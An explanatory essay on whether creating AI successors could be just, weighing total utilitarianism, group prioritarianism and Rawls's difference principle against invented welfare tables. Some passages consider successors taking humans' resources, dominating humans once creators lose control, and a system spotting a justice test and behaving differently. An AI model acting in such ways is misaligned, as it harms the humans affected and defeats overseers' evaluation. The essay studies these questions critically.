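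Option N has 100 humans with 10 units of welfare each, and each successor would have 1,000. Each exchange replaces one human with ten successors. The first exchange raises total welfare from 1,000 to 10,990 and average welfare from 10 to about 101, and each further exchange raises both again. After 100 exchanges, there are 1,000 successors and no humans, and total welfare is one million. If every population in the series is better than the one before, this final population is better than the original 100 humans.

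Giving priority to the worse off doesn't stop the series. Prioritarians give a benefit more weight when its recipient is worse off, and one way to do this is to add up the square roots of everyone's welfare. A human with a welfare of 10 then contributes about 3.2, and ten successors at 1,000 contribute about 316. This makes the final population 100 times better than the first, rather than 1,000 times better as on the total view, but each exchange is still an improvement. Hong notes that the result would be the same even if welfare above the human maximum counted for nothing, because ten beings at the maximum are better than one.

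The series of exchanges fails on a strong person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. A successor who would otherwise never have existed is not better off for existing, so no exchange is an improvement. Hong argues that the two populations can't be equally good either. Suppose a successor called Super Siri exists in the second population but not in the first. Making her 100 times happier would improve the second population. If the two had been equally good, the second would now be better than the first, which the view rules out because it is still not better for anyone in the first. So the populations must be incomparable.

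Such a view has implications that are hard to accept. On the version that Hong describes, a world where only Alice ever lives is incomparable with one where someone kills Alice to create Bob. The killing makes things worse only compared with a world where both live. The view also gives no reason to prefer future humans to future successors. Weaker person-affecting views treat effects on particular people as one consideration among several, so total welfare can still favor replacement.

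### Group prioritarianism

Hong proposes giving priority to worse-off groups. In one of his examples, a nature reserve would let 100 polar bears live at 5 units a year each, while a shopping mall on the same land would give 1,000 humans one extra unit each and wipe out the bears. The mall produces more welfare, but many people would save the bears. Hong explains this without treating biodiversity as a value in itself. He adds up the welfare in each group and applies a function *g* that rises more and more slowly:

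Overall goodness = *g*(total welfare of successors) + *g*(total welfare of humans)

Suppose that successors get 1,000 times as much welfare from each unit of resources. If humans receive *x* percent, successors receive *y* percent, and *g* is the square root, the best division maximizes √(1000*y) + √*x* subject to *x* + *y* = 100. At that division, giving slightly more to either group would add the same amount of goodness, so *y* = 1000*x* and humans receive 100/1001 percent, or about 0.1%. If *g* is the natural logarithm, the factor of 1,000 only adds a constant, which doesn't affect the division, so each group receives half.

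The theory therefore depends heavily on the choice of *g*, and Hong uses the square root mainly because it is simple. A cube root would give humans about 3% instead of 0.1%. On an Earth that can support eight billion people, 0.1% would support about eight million. With the square root, the human share also shrinks as successors become more efficient. If they were 10,000 times as efficient as humans, humans would get 0.01%, the figure that Shulman and Bostrom suggest as a compromise.

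In a small world, using the square root would not protect any humans. If one human remains in a population of 100, and human welfare is set at 1, overall goodness is about 315.6. If no humans remain, it is about 316.2, so replacing even the last human is an improvement. The theory reliably protects humanity only with a more sharply curved function, and someone who did not already want to protect humanity would have little reason to choose one.

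Dividing beings into groups raises a similar problem. If every individual is a separate group, the theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to one group, it no longer protects humans as such. Hong suggests that a relevant grouping should help explain large differences in welfare, as the division between humans and super-beneficiaries would. But Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. If ten such kinds of digital minds each counted as a group, humans would get one eleventh of the resources under the logarithm instead of half.

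Hong thinks we have to decide which groups matter partly by asking which divisions of resources seem right. This is a sensible way to make one's convictions consistent, but it won't persuade a supporter of replacement, who has different convictions about how to divide resources.

The theory also has some results its supporters would not want. If a society has a few very rich royals and an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, the population's total welfare may exceed that of the royals. The theory could then favor creating one more royal with a mediocre life over doubling the welfare of everyone else. Hong suggests that a different way of measuring a group's welfare might avoid this, but he is prepared to accept the result.

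He also thinks that a group's past should count, so a people whose oppression has ended may still be owed something. But humans have a long past and successors have none, so all the happiness of earlier generations would reduce the priority of future humans, possibly to the point where they received nothing.

### The five options by total welfare

Applied to the invented example, the total view favors displacement. The last two columns use Hong's formula with each function.

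| Option | Humans' total | Successors' total | Combined total | Group score, square root | Group score, logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 1,000 | – | 1,000 | not comparable | not comparable |
| S | 1,200 | 100,000 | 101,200 | 351 | 18.6 |
| F | 4,000 | 60,000 | 64,000 | 308 | 19.3 |
| D | 600 | 200,000 | 200,600 | 472 | 18.6 |
| P | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 89 | 15.2 |

A total utilitarian would choose D, although it is the only option that leaves the humans with less than they have in N. A total utilitarian would also rank P above N, even though the successors in P have lives barely worth living.

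Group prioritarianism with a square root also ranks D first. With a logarithm, F is best, and S and D tie. N has no score because Hong holds that populations containing different groups are incomparable. He adopts this rule so that merely dividing people into new groups never counts as an improvement. His theory can therefore help to divide resources between humans and successors, but it can't settle whether to create successors.

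### Does a better outcome justify wronging people?

Even if D is the best outcome, the creators may have no right to bring it about. Hong assumes for the sake of argument that they do, but he doesn't dismiss the opposing view. Most people who believe in rights think that a surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor and use his organs to save five patients, even though five survivors are better than one.

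Few people think that rights are absolute, though. A hiker may break into a locked cabin to save a child from freezing, and some would say that D is also permissible, with 200 times as much welfare at stake. But the child will die if the hiker respects the owner's property, whereas no successor dies or goes without anything if the creators choose N. The creators therefore can't use the usual excuse for infringing a right, that someone would otherwise suffer a serious loss.

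Once the successors exist, their good can be weighed against the claims of humans. If they were living at 100 in option S and could rise to 200 by taking resources from the humans, each successor would gain 100 and each human would fall from 12 to 6. The humans would then have to rely on their right to what they own, or on the priority of those who are worse off, which is a weaker position than they had before anyone built the successors.

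The creators could also get about half the total welfare of D by choosing S, without making any human worse off than in N. A total utilitarian would regard losing the other half as a terrible waste. Anyone who thinks that rights limit the pursuit of good outcomes would say that the creators had no permission to produce that extra welfare at the humans' expense.

### Successors as insurance against extinction

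Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, make a narrower case that doesn't require humans to give way to successors. They assume that humans collectively have great value and ought to survive. But they think that if runaway climate change or an incurable virus made extinction almost unavoidable, people should try to pass on some of that value. Humanoid robots might learn to imitate particular people, as a robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* studies a sick girl so that it can take her place if she dies.

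Lavazza and Vilaça concede that the robots would preserve only part of what humans value, since they would probably not be conscious. The robots might still behave well towards one another, add to knowledge and perhaps restart biological life. Someone would also have to decide whom to copy and which traits to keep. Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that voters could agree on these choices and would leave them to a machine-learning algorithm, though they suggest that people could vote to use one. This is odd, because experts would first have to teach the algorithm which human traits are good.

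Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, compares the plan to an insurance policy and objects that the money might be better spent on preventing extinction. A hostile AI that caused human extinction might also stop anyone from building the successors. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) answer in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* that prevention is compatible with their approach. That seems right in principle, although prevention and building successors would compete for the same engineers.

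Erler also doubts that unconscious successors would be worth much. He argues that few people would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even if they spent them writing a great novel that nobody would ever consciously read. He thinks the case would be much stronger if the successors were conscious.

Consciousness would make the insurance more valuable, but it would also bring back the conflict with humans. An unconscious robot in storage probably has no welfare to weigh against anyone's, but a conscious robot that has to live beside people to learn from them would have claims of its own, possibly decades before any extinction and even if none occurred.

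## Does Rawls's difference principle apply to AI successors at all?

An obvious objection to option D, which the total view favors, is that it takes from the group with the least. The best-known principle against this is the American philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which requires social and economic inequalities to be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Rawls proposed it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) for societies of human beings who need one another's help. A society that creates AI successors may not fit that description for long.

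### What the principle covers

The difference principle distributes primary goods, not welfare. Primary goods are the things citizens need whatever they want out of life, such as rights, opportunities, income, wealth and the bases of self-respect. Rawls did not think a citizen should get more of them because she wanted them more intensely. He expected citizens to adjust their aims to the share they could reasonably count on. Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries would therefore have no right to more electricity merely because they got more pleasure from it.

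The numbers in the invented example measure welfare, but the difference principle compares shares of primary goods, so applying it requires reading the numbers as an index of those goods. Gustafsson (2018) makes the same substitution in his own examples in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*.

The difference principle compares typical members of broad social groups, and for simplicity Rawls often assumed only two, the more advantaged and the less advantaged. So if one investor loses his savings in a well-run economy, that does not show the economy is unjust.

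The difference principle also applies only to what Rawls called the basic structure of society, which includes the constitution, the law of property, the organization of the economy and the family. These institutions shape people's chances in life. A woman who leaves her money to a well-off nephew does not violate the principle, although a law of inheritance might. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) objects that researchers who use Rawls to assess algorithms need principles for individual actions, which he was not offering. A laboratory's decision to train a new model looks more like an individual action than part of the basic structure.

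Rawls ranks the difference principle below both equal basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the right to vote, and fair equality of opportunity. He did not allow a society to trade either for more income. If successors made every human rich but ended their political rights, the arrangement would be unjust even if it satisfied the difference principle. For the same reason, Dean Ball's passengers in a very nice car would have a complaint under Rawls's theory.

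Gustafsson notes that a duty to save enough for the future also ranks above the difference principle. Rawls used this duty to settle what one generation owes the next. People who think of AI successors as humanity's next generation therefore can't assume that the difference principle governs what we owe them.

### Choosing without knowing who you are

Rawls defended his principles with a thought experiment he called the original position, in which people choose the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They want to do well for themselves, but they do not know their class, talents, religion or aims, so they cannot design rules that favor people like themselves. They also do not know how advanced their society's technology is. Rawls thought they would choose equal liberties, fair opportunity and the difference principle.

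Rawls denied that the people behind the veil must be extremely cautious. Maximin, as a rule for taking risks, means judging each option by its worst possible result, however unlikely. Rawls agreed that this would be a foolish way to handle ordinary risks. He said only that the people behind the veil could not give themselves an equal chance of turning out to be anyone, because they would have no facts on which to base that estimate.

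Gustafsson argues that people behind the veil of ignorance would still reject the difference principle. In his first case, a society chooses between two basic structures. The first gives an even chance that Alice gets 5 and Bob gets 1, and an even chance of the reverse. The second gives both of them 2 for certain. If the difference principle judges final outcomes by the position of the worst off, it selects the second, because the worst off person gets 2 instead of 1. But Alice and Bob would each expect 3 on average under the first, so both would prefer it, and people behind the veil can see this without knowing which of the two they are. Rawls preferred to compare people's expectations, and a principle that did so would choose the first structure, so this case alone does not refute his view.

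### Two meanings of reciprocity

In his last book on the subject, *Justice as Fairness* (2001), Rawls relied more on reciprocity, the idea that the terms of cooperation should benefit everyone who cooperates. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, accepts the difference principle but thinks this defense of it fails. An invented example shows why, using two equal-sized groups whose incomes depend on how heavily the state taxes high earners.

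| Arrangement | Less advantaged | More advantaged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Best for the less advantaged | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Highest total | 18 | 45 | 63 |
| Best for the more advantaged | 11 | 50 | 61 |

Incomes are low under equal division because nobody has a financial reason to train for a difficult job. As taxes fall, both groups gain until the less advantaged have an income of 20. Any further tax cut helps the more advantaged at the expense of the less advantaged. Rawls thought reciprocity required society to stop cutting taxes at that point, as the difference principle recommends.

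Otsuka objects that this depends on moving through the possible tax rates in one direction. The arrangement with the highest total also benefits everyone when compared directly with equal division, since one group rises from 10 to 18 and the other from 10 to 45. It might look better still behind the veil, where people with an equal chance of being in either group would expect 31.5 from it and only 25 under the difference principle. Otsuka thinks Rawls had no good reason to deny them that equal chance, and that they would choose the highest average income as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum.

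Otsuka finds a better argument in a different meaning of reciprocity, which requires that people be able to justify an arrangement to each person it affects. Under the difference principle, the better-off group would have 30 and the worse-off group 20. If the better-off group insists on 45, the worse-off group, which would be behind either way, drops to 18. He does not think the better off could justify this to the people who lose.

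Otsuka illustrates the difference with a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A family can move to the city, where their healthy child would have a welfare of 20 and their disabled child 10, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would have 25 and the disabled child 6. The suburb gives the higher total, but Otsuka thinks the disabled child has the stronger claim. If the family instead had one child, with an even chance of being healthy or disabled, the parents should choose the suburb, because the same child stands to gain or lose and can expect 15.5 there instead of 15 in the city. Reasoning from behind the veil treats the two children as if they were this one child.

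If reciprocity means mutual advantage, the difference principle applies only among parties who can gain from one another, and successors might have nothing to gain from humans. If it instead means justifiability to each person, a human who contributes nothing can still ask for a justification.

### AI as part of the basic structure

The least controversial way to bring AI under the difference principle is to treat it as part of society's institutions, with only humans making claims. Iason Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, takes this approach in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He points out that algorithms already help decide who gets bail, public housing or a loan, and that they change how the people involved behave. For example, when a credit-scoring system labels a borrower a risk, her loan becomes more expensive, which makes her more likely to default.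 Gabriel concludes that the institution and its software form a single system.

He gives two reasons why principles of justice apply to such systems. The systems profoundly affect people's chances in life, and they also affect what Rawls called background justice, the conditions people need to deal with one another on fair terms. Transactions that are harmless individually can together leave some people so poor that they have to accept whatever the rich offer. Ball's companies, which hand control to AI systems one lawful contract at a time, are an example of this, and the state might have to regulate the overall result.

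Gabriel argues that once a technology becomes part of a relevant institution, it is unjust if it leaves the worst off in a worse position in absolute terms, however efficient it is. The full standard also requires the system to make the worst off as well off as they could be under any alternative design. Building whatever is profitable and taxing the winners later is not enough, because a welfare payment can replace a lost wage but may do little for the self-respect of someone the economy no longer needs.

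This answers much of the objection that Rawls was not writing about individual actions. A successor that allocated capital, ran factories and advised ministers would be part of the basic structure. A laboratory that trained one and kept it on an isolated computer would not yet have changed that structure, but Gabriel thinks justice also limits what people do outside it. He adds that citizens have a right to influence decisions about any technology with a large enough impact, because otherwise they would cede too much control over the future to private companies.

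Gabriel was writing about tools, which have no claims, so on his approach the successors' welfare in the invented example would not count at all. That seems right if successors are programs without interests, but if they do have interests, the approach leaves out most of the population.

### Could a successor be a citizen?

Rawls held that citizens are free and equal because they have two "moral powers". The first is a capacity for a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand, apply and be motivated by fair terms of cooperation. The second is a capacity for a conception of the good, which is the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes one's own life worthwhile. Cooperation takes both, because a person needs aims to advance by cooperating and a reason to respect other people's aims.

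In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that an AI system could have both powers without being sentient, that is, without any experiences that feel good or bad. Such a system would be a person in Rawls's political sense, with valid claims of its own.

A sense of justice seems to require more than good behavior. Rawls distinguished between citizens who act from principles of justice and those who comply only while it suits them and would defect if the balance of power changed. The distinction appears to be about inner motives, which a system without experiences might not have. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that Rawls cared about reliability. On their reading, a citizen with a sense of justice keeps to fair terms even when breaking them would be advantageous, and a machine could have that disposition too. They say researchers could test for it by simulating a vote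 in which the system is sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, but concede that a sophisticated system might recognize the test and behave differently.

It is harder to believe that an AI system could have the second power, the capacity for a conception of the good. Perhaps nothing matters to a system that feels nothing, just as profit and loss don't matter to a spreadsheet. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer that people can have aims that do not refer to their feelings. An artist may care about her work and be indifferent to her own happiness, and Rawls would not have denied that she had a conception of the good. A system devoted to scientific research could use income to buy computing power and would benefit from laws that stopped others from interfering.

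Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also appeal to fairness. Suppose non-sentient systems have worked beside humans for years, obeyed just laws and helped to produce a surplus. When the humans divide it, they tell the systems that "you may put in but you cannot take out", because the systems have no experiences. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think anyone could justify this to the systems.

A critic might object that their standard would also admit corporations. A company can have aims, revise them, obey the law and put money to good use, but nobody thinks the difference principle protects the poorest company. The best answer is probably that a company makes its decisions through people who are already citizens, so counting the company as a citizen would count them twice. An AI system that made its own decisions would have no such members. Still, the example of the surplus is persuasive partly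 because it is hard to picture a longtime colleague without imagining that the colleague cares about the outcome.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not claim any present system has the two powers, and they do not expect the powers to emerge unless engineers deliberately design for them. They also do not think a system would have to be more capable than a human to have them. Greater capability would not make a successor a citizen either, because the successor might still have no stable view of its own good.

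### Revise, reject, extend or rethink

If such systems ever existed, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that followers of Rawls would have four options.

One could revise Rawls's account of the person to require sentience. But Rawls wanted an account that citizens could accept whatever their religion or philosophy, and sentience is heavily disputed. It is also unclear how much sentience to require. If any amount is enough, an upgrade that gave an AI system experience as faint as a shrimp's would turn it from an object into an equal citizen. If the standard is normal human experience, a human who feels very little pleasure or pain might fail it.

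Or they could reject the account and adopt a more controversial theory of what persons are. Lazar briefly defended this option in 2023. He and Howells-Whitaker now oppose it, because a theory of justice built on a disputed view of persons would be just as disputed, and citizens are likely to disagree deeply about AI.

They could also extend the existing principles to artificial persons with only small changes. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar object that Rawls wrote for mortal, embodied beings of roughly equal ability, whereas artificial persons could copy themselves, merge and survive indefinitely. The veil of ignorance would be harder to use as well, since it requires people to consider how a principle looks from every position in society, and humans may be unable to do this for a being with no inner life. (A system trained on centuries of human writing might find it easier to understand the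 position of a human.)

Extending Rawls's principles to AI successors could also protect humans less than it seems to. Fair equality of opportunity, which ranks above the difference principle, gives people of similar ability similar prospects of success. If successors were citizens and more capable than any human, they could win every important post without violating this principle.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively prefer a rethink, in which artificial persons would have claims but philosophers would have to work out new principles for a society with such different kinds of members. Humans and artificial persons might share one constitution, or they might deal with each other more as separate peoples do. This may be the most sensible option, but it leaves open whether the new principles would include anything like the difference principle. Someone who takes this option therefore cannot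 yet say that successors have a right to a share on Rawls's terms, or that humans do once successors are citizens too.

### Hume's weaker creatures

The greatest difficulty is that Rawls expected people to cooperate on fair terms only in certain conditions, which he called the circumstances of justice. In these conditions, many people live in the same territory at once. They are similar enough in strength and intelligence that no one can dominate the rest, and anyone's plans can fail if enough others unite against them. Resources are scarce enough to make cooperation worthwhile but not so scarce that it breaks down.

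AI successors might change nearly all of this. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite Aristotle's remark that a god has no need to live in a city, and ask whether the same would be true of artificial persons. Artificial persons with a sense of justice could keep to fair terms of cooperation, but they might not need to agree to any.

Rawls took his account of these conditions largely from David Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Hume argued that people have rules of justice only because the rules are useful. If nature supplied everything in abundance, nobody would bother with property. After a shipwreck, nobody blames a survivor for grabbing whatever will keep him afloat, whoever owns it.

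Hume then imagined a species of rational creatures who live among humans but are much weaker in body and mind. They cannot resist or make anyone regret provoking them. He wrote that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they could own nothing that we wanted to take. The relationship would be "absolute command on the one side, and servile obedience on the other", which Hume did not consider a society.

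Humans would be the weaker creatures in a world with AI successors. Kind successors might give every human a comfortable house, but if Hume was right, the humans could not complain of injustice when the successors wanted the land back. The humans would be in much the same position as those under Bernard Williams's benevolent aliens.

Hume thought the relation between humans and animals was plainly of this kind. He added that Europeans had been tempted to see the native peoples of America the same way, and had thrown off all restraints of justice and even of humanity in dealing with them. This history should make us suspicious of any group that declares another powerless. But suspicion does not solve the problem, because successors who thought humans were powerless might be correct.

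The argument also applies to AI systems that exist now or will soon. A laboratory can retrain or delete its systems, and the systems can do little in return. If someone says that even artificial persons would have no claims of justice while humans could switch them off, that gives the successors of those persons a reason to treat humans the same way later.

### Is justice only for equals?

One reply is that the creators make their decision while humans still hold power, whereas Hume's argument is about what successors would owe humans. The creators and everyone else are still close enough to the conditions Rawls described. The directors of an AI company are rich, but they depend on employees, customers, courts and power stations, and a government could close the company down. Other people can therefore demand that the decision to create successors meet the standards of justice that apply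 among humans, even if they could demand nothing of the successors afterwards.

This seems enough to bring the decision under the difference principle, with humans as the claimants. But the principle binds only the creators, whose power may not last. If they set up a fund to pay every human a share of the profits, the payments will continue only as long as the successors respect the fund. A successor that kept to fair terms only because humans could enforce them would have no reason to continue once humans lost that power. The creators would have to give the successor a sense of justice that met Rawls's demanding definition, and do so before anyone could be sure they had succeeded.

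Other philosophers deny that justice depends on power. Martha Nussbaum argues that social contract theories confuse who makes the principles with whom the principles are for. Someone with a severe mental disability may be unable to negotiate a contract, but that is no reason to deny her its protection. Allen Buchanan similarly contrasts justice as reciprocity with subject-centered justice, which bases people's claims on characteristics such as the capacity to reason or suffer, rather than on what they can contribute or threaten.

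Buchanan also observes that who can contribute depends partly on how people organize their society. A man who cannot read could support himself on a medieval farm but might not find work in a modern city. AI successors could leave almost everyone in that man's position. It is hard to believe that people's claims of justice depend on their usefulness, because the creators could then cancel what they owed the rest of us by making us useless.

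Giving up the link with power does not by itself establish the difference principle. Nussbaum's theory requires that everyone reach a decent level of basic capabilities, such as health and control over one's surroundings, but leaves open how to divide what remains. Humans might then have a right to a good life but not to the largest share that successors could provide. Otsuka's argument would support the stronger claim, since it relies on what one person can justify to another and not on bargaining strength. However, he developed it for groups in a single human society, and someone would have to show that it still works when one group is not human.

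Rawls gives some support to the view that weakness does not remove a claim to justice. He rejected distributing goods according to people's "threat advantage", and people behind the veil of ignorance do not know how strong they are. His test for citizenship is whether someone has the two moral powers, which humans would still have however capable their successors became. Hume's creatures were also rational, so they might well have passed this test. On this reading, the circumstances of justice explain why people normally need principles of justice but do not determine who may appeal to them.

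Rawls also thought people have natural duties, which apply whether or not they have agreed to anything. One is to support just institutions where they exist and to help establish them where they do not. Gabriel thinks a duty of this kind plausibly requires groups that develop new technologies to support just institutions, and not subvert them, when they release what they have built. A strict follower of Hume could object that Rawls derived these duties from the original position as well, and so assumed the circumstances of justice. The objection is weaker when the duties are applied to the creators, because they are still in those circumstances.

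Rawls held that people have a duty to help establish just institutions only if they can do so without too much sacrifice. An AI company could claim that it would lose too much to its competitors by waiting until such institutions exist. A successor with a sense of justice would find it harder to use that excuse, since it might have to give up very little for every human to have a fair share.

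## Would putting the worst off first permit creating successors?

Suppose the creators accept the difference principle and agree that both humans and successors have claims under it. The simplest way to apply it to the invented example is maximin, which means choosing the option in which the worst-off party does best. This requires treating the example's numbers as shares of primary goods, and Rawls would have put equal liberties first. Within those limits, maximin permits creating successors on some terms and rules it out on others.

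### Ranking the five options twice

| Option | Each human | Each successor | Lowest share, counting everyone | Lowest share, counting humans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 10 | – | 10 | 10 |
| S | 12 | 100 | 12 | 12 |
| F | 40 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 6 | 200 | 6 | 6 |
| P | 20 | 2 | 2 | 20 |

Maximin's ranking from best to worst is F, S, N, D, P if it covers everyone who exists, and F, P, S, N, D if it covers only humans. Both rankings put F first and N above D, so a follower of maximin would rather have no successors than have them at the humans' expense.

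The rankings differ most over P, which moves from last place to second if successors don't count. The humans in P have 20 each, which is more than they have in S. The successors have only 2, so if they count, they are the worst-off group and get priority. Maximin protects whoever has least, so anyone who uses it to defend humans who are poorer than their successors must also accept it when the successors are poorer.

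If F were really available, maximin would also count building nothing as the wrong choice, because it would leave every human at 10 when they could have had 40. A patient with a disease that successors could cure might complain about that choice. Anyone who cites Rawls as a reason for caution would therefore have to argue that F isn't really available, or that it would take away liberties that matter more.

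### When the number of beings changes

Maximin works best for comparing different ways of treating the same people. Creating successors changes who exists, so applying maximin to that decision produces some strange results.

A commenter on the post *Jane English on Rawls and duties to future generations* argued that the difference principle would usually favor extinction, because some future people will probably have lives worse than not existing, and nobody would if humanity died out.

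Another commenter replied that this depends on how broadly we read the principle. On a broad reading, it forbids any act that helps bring about an unjust inequality, including having a child who turns out to be poor. On a narrow reading, it governs only laws and institutions that predictably produce such inequalities. This commenter preferred the narrow reading, partly because the broad one might forbid almost everything people do.

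The narrow reading is closer to what Rawls intended, but it doesn't remove the problem. The difference principle may not apply if one engineer privately builds one badly off successor. But a law licensing companies to build a million of them would be an institution, and its effects would include a new worst-off class.

*Population-adjusted egalitarianism* (Zuber 2018) discusses a version of maximin that compares only the lowest level of welfare, whatever the number of people. On that version, one human living alone at 41 would be better than F, where 1,100 beings have at least 40. Leximin, which breaks ties by comparing the next worst off, makes no difference here because there is no tie. Another version errs in the opposite direction by ranking a population with excellent lives below one with just one more member, even if everyone in the larger population is barely above some critical level.

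Zuber himself proposes multiplying the lowest welfare, when it is positive, by a weight that can rise with population size. If the weight is the square root of the population, N scores 100 and D scores about 199. D then beats N, although the humans are the worst off in D and have lost 4 each. N stays ahead of D only if the weight rises by less than two thirds as the population grows from 100 to 1,100. So giving much weight to population size can bring back the result that maximin seemed to prevent.

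Giving no weight to numbers is also a drawback. Maximin ranks P below N, even though P raises the humans' welfare from 10 to 20 and adds 1,000 successors whose lives are worth living. *Egalitarian Concerns and Population Change* (Arrhenius 2013) reports that Derek Parfit denied that inequality makes an outcome worse when it arises only because extra people exist. Nobody in P would have been better off in N, so it is hard to say for whose sake we should prefer N.

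Zuber also describes a present generation that shares a natural resource with a future generation and decides how large the future generation will be. If the number of people has no weight, the best size under maximin is always zero, however productive future people would be, because they would use some of the resource and could give nothing back. Successors who live alongside humans can give something back, as they do in S and F, and under this kind of maximin that would be the only reason to create them.

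Followers of Rawls have not settled these questions. In *The good news about just saving*, Mogensen lists populations of variable size among the conceptual problems that a Rawlsian theory of justice between generations has yet to solve.

### Options that wrong nobody

Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Person-Affecting Paretian Egalitarianism with Variable Population Size*, start from people's complaints instead of from how badly off the worst-off person is. They define an option as just if and only if it wrongs no one. They assume that an option cannot wrong someone who never exists under it, or someone for whom it is the best option available.

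If the creators could choose only N or P, P would therefore wrong nobody, because the humans would have 20 instead of 10 and the successors would have lives worth living instead of no lives. Maximin gives the opposite answer. But if S is also available, the successors in P have a serious complaint, because they could have had 100 instead of 2.

Tungodden and Vallentyne propose a procedure for deciding among many options. It first discards inefficient options, meaning those for which another option has a better pattern of benefits, regardless of who occupies which position. The most equal of the efficient options is just. The procedure then rules out any other option in which someone who exists is worse off than in the just one, and repeats these steps with whatever remains.

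In the invented example, S, F and D are efficient, and F is the most equal of them by any ordinary measure. The humans have less than 40 in every other option, so only F is just, and even choosing N wrongs them. As under maximin, refusing to create successors can be an injustice when a fair way of living with them is available.

The procedure gives a more troubling result if the creators can choose only N or D. D is just because it has the better pattern, and N is also just because the humans are better off there than in D. The creators may therefore lower the humans from 10 to 6 to make room for successors.

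Tungodden and Vallentyne noticed this problem and disagree about it. They consider several conditions against what they call gratuitous deprivation, all of which give some priority to people who will exist anyway. The weakest condition does not cover D, but a stronger one, which Vallentyne accepts, does. Tungodden rejects all of them because even the weakest would forbid reducing one person's benefits from 100 to 99 so that several other people could exist at 99.

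Tungodden's example is a good objection to an absolute rule, but it helps much less in defending D, where the humans lose 40% of what they have. Michael Otsuka's case of the adoptive parent, who should not shorten one daughter's life so that another can exist, also supports Vallentyne here.

### The two-stage problem

Between N and S, maximin permits the creators to create the successors, because every human gets 2 more in S. Once the successors exist, however, nobody can return to N by declining to create them, so the relevant comparison is between S and F. Humans are the worst off in S, with 12, and could have 40 in F. The creators therefore act unjustly if they stop at S, even though every human is better off there than in N.

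Tungodden and Vallentyne's framework makes the justice of an option depend on which other options are available. S is just if the only alternative is N, but not if the creators could also reach F. The creators therefore have to judge the whole plan, including what they will do after the successors exist, and can't justify the first stage by comparing it with doing nothing.

A company deciding whether to open a factory in a poor town is in a similar position. It could easily afford good wages, but it offers slightly more than people earn now. The townspeople may be right both to take the jobs and to say that the company is cheating them. Pointing out that they were poorer before the company came doesn't answer their complaint.

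The view that nobody has a duty to build successors leads to a puzzle. It implies that creators act wrongly if they choose S but not if they choose N, even though the humans prefer S. Creators unwilling to share would then have a moral reason to build nothing, which would leave each human 2 worse off. Maximin avoids the puzzle, but only by treating N as the worse choice. Perhaps the best solution is for humans to accept S when it is truly the most they can get, without giving up their claim to the rest.

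"The most they can get" means the most the technology allows. S would be just if the technology could not produce F. But S would still be unjust if F were possible and the company's investors would not pay for it, because the creators could not use their own investors' refusal as an excuse.

Often the creators would not know which outcome they would get. Suppose it could be either F or D. If they judge a plan by its worst possible result, any chance of D rules out creation. If they judge it by each human's expected share, creation is better than N whenever the chance of F is above about 12%. That would let them take a risk of up to about 88% of making every human poorer, which is not what people usually mean by putting the worst off first.

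The situation is even worse if the successors control the division. Each of them has 200 units in D, 100 in S and 60 in F, so selfish successors would choose D. Benevolent successors might also choose D if they simply added up everyone's welfare, weighting it equally, because moving from S to F would give the humans 2,800 units but take 40,000 from the successors. Humans would be safe only with successors who gave priority to the worst off, or who respected human claims for some other reason.

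Creators who expect to lose control are therefore choosing between N and whatever the successors will do. They can't count F as an option just because it is physically possible. If the successors are likely to bring about D, both ways of applying maximin favor N. The successors might be to blame for taking the humans' share, but the creators would also be partly to blame, as a trustee would be if he gave an orphan's money to someone he knew would keep it.

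### Richer successors, humans no poorer

The humans in S might still object to the successors' wealth even if no available option gave humans more than 12. Suppose the successors find a way to raise themselves from 100 to 1,000 while every human stays at 12.

Maximin is neutral about this change, and leximin favors it. Rawls's own position is harder to state. In a diagram in *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) treats one person's gain as no improvement unless the other person also gains, so the successors' gain would make no difference. But he also writes that an equal distribution is preferable unless another distribution makes both people better off. On that wording, if we could choose only between S and a society with everyone at 12, we should choose the equal society, even though 1,000 successors would each lose 88 and nobody would gain.

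Parfit called this kind of problem the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, reducing it by making some people worse off must be an improvement in at least one respect, even if it benefits nobody. Most people would call it spite if humans destroyed the successors' favorite virtual worlds and gained nothing from doing so.

Rawls relies less than some other egalitarians on the idea that equality of wealth matters for its own sake. As Otsuka points out, Rawls classified the equal basic liberties as an idea of equality and the difference principle as an idea of reciprocity. Someone who shares his view can ask how the successors' wealth would affect people's liberties and standing without assuming that the gap in wealth is itself bad.

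In practice, the humans would probably not stay at 12. They would have to bid for scarce goods, such as land, a good lawyer's time and legislators' attention, against successors who had become ten times richer. The successors' gain would then make humans worse off, so the levelling-down objection would not apply to limiting it, because the limit would benefit someone.

Even if the successors never outbid anyone, they might be able to dominate humans. A tenant whose landlord can evict him at any time has to keep the landlord happy, even if the rent is low and the landlord is kind. Humans whose electricity, hospitals and newspapers belonged to successors would be in the same position. This is a strong objection, but it mostly supports limits on what wealth can control. The objection would have much less force if the successors moved to the asteroid belt and left human affairs alone.

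Status is a further reason to object, since Rawls counted the bases of self-respect among the primary goods. A law that required humans to stand aside for successors would damage those bases, even if it cost nobody any money. It is less clear that they would be damaged merely because successors elsewhere enjoyed music a thousand times more than humans could.

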